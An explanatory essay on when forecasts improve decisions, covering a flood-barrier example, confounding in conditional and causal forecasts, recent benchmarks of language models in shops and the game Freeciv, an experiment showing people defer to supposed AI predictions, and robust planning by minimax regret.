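At 90% accuracy, more than half of the warnings are false alarms, because floods are rare. The forecast is still worth over three quarters as much as a perfect one, because a false alarm costs much less than a missed flood. If accuracy is below about 56%, the town does better to ignore the forecaster. If it trusts one who is right half the time, it pays $9 million on average, $1 million more than it would without a forecast.

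Even an accurate forecast can be worth nothing if it doesn't change the decision. The barrier is worth building only if the chance of a flood is above 10%, the ratio of the barrier's cost to the damage it prevents. If better data lower the estimate from 8% to 2%, the town still doesn't build it. If the warning comes three days ahead and the barrier takes a week to build, even a perfect forecast is worth nothing for this decision, though people could still use it to move their cars. And if the barrier cost only $1 million, the town would always build it, and perfect foresight would save just $0.92 million.

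Contests such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup measure the accuracy of forecasts, not whether they improve decisions. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), a paper on combining language models' predictions with existing forecasts, acknowledges that its improvements are in accuracy and not in the quality of decisions. Good Judgment collects its question topics from people who have decisions to make, and warns that forecasting can otherwise become "a parlor game". The forecaster behind Telling the Future thinks using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. A decision maker can't do much with the probability of one outcome alone. They also need to know why it is likely, what would make it less likely, and how the alternatives compare.

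### How an accurate forecast can mislead

The town knew its barrier would work, but planners often don't know what their actions will do, and they may hope to learn this from a forecast.

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone in 2025 who wants to know whether a Democratic victory in the 2026 elections would harm the American economy. It seems natural to ask a forecaster how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win, and how likely if they lose. But a bad economy under a Republican president could itself help the Democrats to win, and then last into 2027. Here are some invented numbers, in which the election has no effect on the economy at all:

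| Economy before the election | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (50% likely) | 80% | 70% |
| Good (50% likely) | 40% | 20% |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would put the chance of a bad economy at 53% if the Democrats win and about 33% if they lose. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter who took the 20-point difference for the effect of voting Democratic would be wrong. The earlier state of the economy is a confounder because it affects both who wins and how the economy does afterward.

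If the forecaster knows about the confounder, you can correct for it by asking for separate forecasts for a good and a bad economy before the election. In each case, the result of the vote makes no difference to the forecast. With more possible confounders, such as a war or new tariffs, you can split the question further, which takes an AI little computation. At least one company tries something like this, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody has studied how well it works. The choice of variables also matters, because holding the tax policy of 2027 fixed removes one of the ways the election could affect the economy.

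Splitting the question doesn't help with confounders that nobody recorded. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, studied this problem in shops. A retailer that expects strong demand might offer deeper discounts, so that low prices coincide with high sales partly because demand was already high. Let *q* be sales, *p* the price and ξ the demand that the retailer anticipates but the data don't show. In the simplest version,

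log *q* = β log *p* + ξ + ε and log *p* = −δξ + ν,

where β is the true effect of price, δ is how strongly the retailer reacts to expected demand, and ε and ν are random variation. A model fitted to the sales records learns the slope

β − δ Var(ξ)/Var(log *p*).

Suppose β is −2, so that raising the price by 1% lowers sales by about 2%, and the second term is 0.5. The model learns −2.5. The retailer can use −2.5 to forecast sales from the prices it normally sets, but it should use −2 to decide what price to set. More records of the same behaviour would make the estimate of −2.5 more precise without moving it closer to −2.

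Hong and colleagues tested two older methods and five recent models that forecast from tables or series of numbers. They used simulated sales of paper tissues in 731 stores, so they could calculate what sales would have been at a different price. When a hidden factor affected both price and sales, more data generally improved the forecasts but not the predicted effects of changing a price. One of the five recent models was trained specifically to predict the effects of actions, but it did no better than the others.

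Economists deal with hidden confounders by looking for something that moves the price for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a change in a supplier's costs. An econometric method built to use this information predicted the effects of price changes best. But when Hong and colleagues gave the same information to the other models as extra data, all of them got worse at predicting those effects, and three did worse than a prediction of no effect. Most of the models that work on tables forecast sales better with the extra data, so a retailer who chose between versions by forecast accuracy would have picked the ones that were worse for setting prices.

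Real sales records can't show what would have happened at another price, so with real data the team checked only whether the models predicted lower sales after a 10% price rise. For breakfast cereals, the most accurate forecaster predicted a drop in 84% of cases. The econometric method always predicted one, although its forecasts were clearly less accurate. Good forecasters' failures are more striking because the test is fairly easy, and anyone who assumes that higher prices reduce sales would score 100%.

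### One saved game, one change

According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The systems didn't seem to fully understand conditional questions. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement. They wouldn't say whether current systems were better or worse than an average smart person, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters.

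Causal questions are even harder to test, because the real world runs only once. For *ForecastBench-Sim*, the institute therefore uses the strategy game Freeciv. It copies a game saved at turn 60, changes one thing in the copy and lets both versions continue. It can then use the changed copy to score a causal forecast, written *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)), which can differ from the conditional forecast *P*(*Y* | *X*). For example, successful civilisations might become republics more often than others, which would raise the conditional forecast of success for a republic without showing whether becoming one helps a player succeed.

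The first trials either turned one civilisation into a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models in the main comparison made better forecasts for the changed game once they knew about the change, but the improvements were small, between 0.013 and 0.062. In a further trial with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score (where lower is better) stayed about the same, at 0.165, when the instructions included a condition that changed nothing. With the switch to a republic, it rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by always saying 50%. The model was therefore responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". The institute describes these trials as demonstrations, and they are too small to rank models.

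Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test with the same game, using 475 worlds and eleven newer models. They edited features such as a civilisation's treasury, its cities and its attitude to its neighbours, and also made placebo edits that should have had almost no effect. Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but all eleven predicted its size poorly in the main setting. They scored below zero on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and predicting no effect scores 0. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Even when a model got the direction right, its predicted effect was often more than twice the real one. The models also generally changed their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real edit.

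Predicting no effect would have scored zero however noisy the game was, so chance doesn't explain the negative scores. When Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same reports along with extra tools and a manual on how the game works, its score rose from −0.60 to +0.13. This suggests that the models lacked knowledge of how the game works, which is a problem for real policy too because no such manual exists for a national economy.

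Li and colleagues also tested whether advice from these models helped a weaker model play the game. They compared plans the weaker model had reviewed by itself with plans revised on the advice of four models. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised its score by an average of 1.40 and 1.28 points. Advice from Kimi K3, the best of the four at ordinary forecasting, lowered it by 0.66. With only four advisers, this is weak evidence about what makes a good one, but it is a reason not to choose an adviser by forecasting scores alone.

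Two of the cases show how advice can help or hurt. In one, the player had treated a conditional forecast of its losses as certain. Claude Opus 5 pointed out the mistake and told the player to spend its remaining gold on a single well-defended unit, which saved two cities. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences. No attack came, so the player had given up research for nothing.

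Some evidence also comes from real policies. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four language models on 40 policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had already measured. The models were right 79.6% of the time overall, and 69.3% of the time when they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached 96.3% overall. One of the hardest cases was a study of day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Lateness increased, apparently because parents began to treat the fine as a price, and the models got this right only 39% of the time.

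Asking the models to reason step by step raised their overall accuracy to 95.5%. But accuracy fell to 57.1% when the instructions mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, so planners should avoid mentioning the answer they expect. The studies were well known and most were probably in the models' training data, so these figures may overstate how well the models would predict the effects of a new policy.

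### Acting as if the machine already knows

A forecast can also affect planning because people believe in it, even if it contains no information. Naito and Shirado (2026) studied this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a small-scale version of Newcomb's problem with 1,305 participants across four experiments. Box A always held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that box B contained $3 only if it had predicted they would take box B alone. They didn't say what the prediction was or how accurate the AI might be. In fact there was no predictor, and the researchers had fixed the "predictions" in advance.

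In the first experiment, with 200 people, 41% of those who thought an AI had predicted their choice left the $1 behind. In a comparison group, a random wheel decided what was in box B, and 26% did so. The second experiment had 601 participants and gave a clearer result:

| What determined the contents of box B | Share who took only box B |
|---|---|
| A random generator | 15.3% |
| A random generator, after ten practice draws | 15.3% |
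| An AI | 45.0% |
| An AI, after a conversation with it | 42.0% |

The conversation consisted of eight exchanges with a chatbot that asked about the participant's purchases and attitude to risk. The chatbot was instructed to make people feel "understood" and "predicted", and to finish by saying that it knew what they would do next. The words "AI system" were enough to produce the effect, and the conversation did not detectably change it.

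Across both experiments, the AI multiplied the odds that someone would give up the $1 by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). People in the AI groups earned 10.7% less than if everybody had taken both boxes, assuming box B was always full, and 42.9% less assuming it was always empty. People who knew more about AI were more likely to leave the dollar, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the effect. Belief in free will made no difference.

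Naito and Shirado caution that leaving the $1 isn't necessarily irrational. With these payoffs, someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, as evidential decision theory recommends, should take only box B if they think the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. But the average participant in the AI groups of the second experiment thought it would be right about 62% of the time, and the estimates of those who took one box didn't differ significantly from those of participants who took both. Some individuals will have been above two thirds, but evidential reasoning probably doesn't account for everyone who took one box. One participant expected the AI to classify them as risk-averse, so they did the opposite and took only box B, which would have been empty if the AI really had predicted the cautious choice.

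The third experiment used imaginary everyday situations. In one, a company where you have had an interview makes offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere. It has made its final decision about you, but you haven't heard it yet. Another company that you like just as much then invites you to an interview, and you must decide whether to go. The other two situations involved a free data coupon for a mobile phone and a choice of jobs on a freelancing website. People gave something up, for example by declining the interview, in 10.6% of choices without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI prediction and 36.6% with a prediction by human experts. They deferred more to human experts than to an AI, perhaps because they disliked the idea of an AI making such judgements, as some of them explained.

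In the fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted "both boxes", so box B was always empty. The share who took only box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last one, twice the 15.3% in the random groups of the second experiment. The prediction failed only when somebody took box B alone, and people made their fifth choice before seeing the fifth result, so nobody had seen more than four failures by then. Naito and Shirado therefore overstate the effect a little when they say it survived five failed predictions in a row. Still, someone who had taken only box B every time would have earned nothing in four rounds before choosing again.

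The AI's predictions never changed, but the share that were correct rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because people who kept finding box B empty started to take both boxes, as the AI had "predicted". Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of it is ordinary learning, since anyone who keeps getting nothing from one box has a good reason to take the other as well. But an observer who looked only at the record would mistake the change in people's behavior for an improvement in the AI's ability to predict it.

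The amounts of money were tiny, and people might think harder about a real job. On the other hand, this AI had no track record. One that had beaten the best human forecasters might have much more influence, and Naito and Shirado suggest studying that next.

### The case for relying on forecasts, and against it

Dan Schwarz, co-founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, told AFP that by 2030 people will look back on how they made decisions as "complete Stone Age thinking". Some organisations already use AI forecasting tools. The start-up Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, and has worked for the British government. Schwarz expects other customers to use forecasts to decide which medical treatments to fund.

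The philosopher Carissa Véliz, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, takes nearly the opposite view in the book *Prophecy* (2026). In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, a summary of the book, Véliz calls many predictions "power plays in disguise". In one story, King Louis XI of France planned to have his astrologer thrown out of a window, but first asked the astrologer how long he would live. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king. The prediction contained no information about the future, but it persuaded Louis to let him live.

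Véliz distinguishes forecasts about nature, such as the weather, from forecasts about people, which can change what those people do. Companies now also use predictions about people to choose who gets a loan or a job. In *unSILOed Podcast's Prophecy and Prediction*, Véliz says that to accept a prediction as a fact is to "obey in advance", and that we should treat predictions we don't like as "invitations for defiance". Lenders and employers should use criteria that people can see and contest. Societies should build resilience and plan for several scenarios instead of relying on long-range predictions.

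The firms are right that good forecasts have become cheap, and the flood example shows how much even an imperfect one can be worth to someone who can act on it. But the evidence that AI systems match the best human forecasters comes mostly from questions about the next few months. Choosing which treatment to fund depends on what would happen under each choice, and the tests in Freeciv and in shops showed that models which forecast well can be poor at predicting that. Schwarz, who is selling the product, may turn out to be right by 2030, but there is still little direct evidence that organisations with AI forecasts make better decisions. Hedge funds can measure their profits, but a government department can't easily find out what would have happened without the forecast.

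Naito and Shirado's experiments support Véliz on one important point. People gave up money because of a prediction that nobody had made. The effect was larger when the supposed predictor was a human expert, which fits Véliz's comparison with ancient oracles. Loans are another strong example, because a bank that turns down an applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid, so its prediction can be wrong without the bank discovering the error. That is a good reason to let applicants see and challenge the criteria.

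Véliz goes too far, however, in saying that our ability to predict what people will do is a sign of manipulation and tyranny and not of knowledge. As Véliz says, it is easy to predict where someone in jail will be tomorrow because somebody is controlling them. But a close friend can often predict what you will choose without controlling you, and entrants in the Metaculus Cup have almost no influence on the governments and companies they make forecasts about. What matters is what the predictor can do with the prediction. A forecast that a borrower will default gives a bank power over the borrower, while the same forecast on a public website might just warn the borrower to spend less.

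Véliz also argues that algorithms can only project the past, so they would never have chosen *Seinfeld*, which did badly with test audiences and became one of the most successful shows ever made. But those audiences were people, not algorithms, and we remember the show because it succeeded. To know whether executives should ignore such forecasts, we would also need to count the shows that tested badly, were made anyway and failed.

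Defying a forecast is useful only when the outcome depends on what you do, as it does for the marathon runner who tends to give up training. The coastal town can't prevent high water, so it should respond to the forecast by putting up the barrier. Véliz, who distinguishes weather forecasts from forecasts about people, would presumably agree. The harder cases combine the two. If a local factory is forecast to close, the workers might be able to save it, but they would be wise to look for other jobs too.

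### Planning for more than one future

Preparation also depends on forecasts, because nobody has the resources to prepare for everything. In Freeciv, GPT-5.6 Sol built unnecessary defences as a precaution, and the player lost research as a result. Planners have to decide how far a plan should depend on a single forecast being right.

More capable language models can be worse at some long-range forecasts, which is one reason for caution. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the start of a series of numbers that was growing faster and faster, and asked for a range of possible later values. Some of the series were weekly measles cases in American states between 1928 and 1962. On these, more capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64 between general capability and forecast quality) but worse ones twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).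 The more capable models detected the growth and continued it, so the top of their range was far too high once the epidemic had passed its peak. On series that grew in a straight line before they dropped, the more capable models did better, as usual.

In most of these tests the models didn't know what the numbers measured. Telling them that the numbers concerned a communicable disease removed most of the problem at twenty weeks. Knowing the subject didn't always help, though. Given figures from Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, then followed the trend anyway and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high. The models made these forecasts quickly and without research, so a full forecasting system might avoid such errors. But yes-or-no questions about whether a series would pass some threshold usually didn't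 reveal the errors, and most of the well-known forecasting contests rely on questions like these.

Suppose the coastal town now has to choose a permanent defence for the next fifty years. The table gives invented figures for the total cost of construction and flood damage, in millions of dollars, under three possible rises in sea level.

| | Small rise | Medium rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
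| Low wall | 10 | 60 | 150 |
| High wall | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Low wall on foundations wide enough to raise it later | 15 | 35 | 60 |

A forecaster puts the chances of a small, medium and large rise at 90%, 8% and 2%. The low wall then has the lowest expected cost, $16.8 million, just ahead of the raisable wall at $17.5 million. If the town trusts the forecast completely, it should build the low wall. But if the right probabilities were 60%, 25% and 15%, the low wall would cost $43.5 million on average and the raisable wall only $26.8 million. By choosing the raisable wall, the town gives up an average of $0.7 million if the forecast is right and saves $16.7 million if the second set of probabilities is right. The raisable wall is a robust plan, meaning that it does tolerably well across many futures even if it isn't the best in the most likely one.

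A common way to look for robust plans is to compare regrets. The regret of a plan in a given future is how much more it costs than the best plan for that future. The low wall's largest regret is 105, because if there is a large rise it costs 150 and the high wall costs 45. The high wall's largest regret is 35, and the raisable wall's is 15. The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the raisable wall.

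This rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody can estimate them, but the choice depends heavily on which futures are in the table. Suppose the table also included an extreme rise in which the low wall would cost 400, the high wall 60 and the raisable wall 200. The raisable wall's largest regret would become 140, so the high wall would become the choice under this rule, even if the chance of an extreme rise were one in a billion. Planners therefore still have to make a forecast when they decide which futures to include.

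The town can also reach the robust plan by ordinary expected cost, if it admits that the forecast might be wrong. Let *w* be the probability it gives to the second set of figures being the right one. The raisable wall is cheaper on average if

16.75*w* > 0.7(1 − *w*),

which is true whenever *w* is above 4%. No forecaster has a tested record over fifty years, so it would be hard to justify being more than 96% sure of the first set. For next week's storm, where forecasts have a long record, the town can reasonably follow the forecast and save the cost of extra precautions.

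Building a sea wall on foundations wide enough for it to be raised later also makes later forecasts more valuable. The town can agree today to add height once the average sea level passes a certain mark, and use each new forecast to judge how soon it will need the money. With an ordinary low wall, it could do little if it learned in twenty years that the sea was rising faster than expected.
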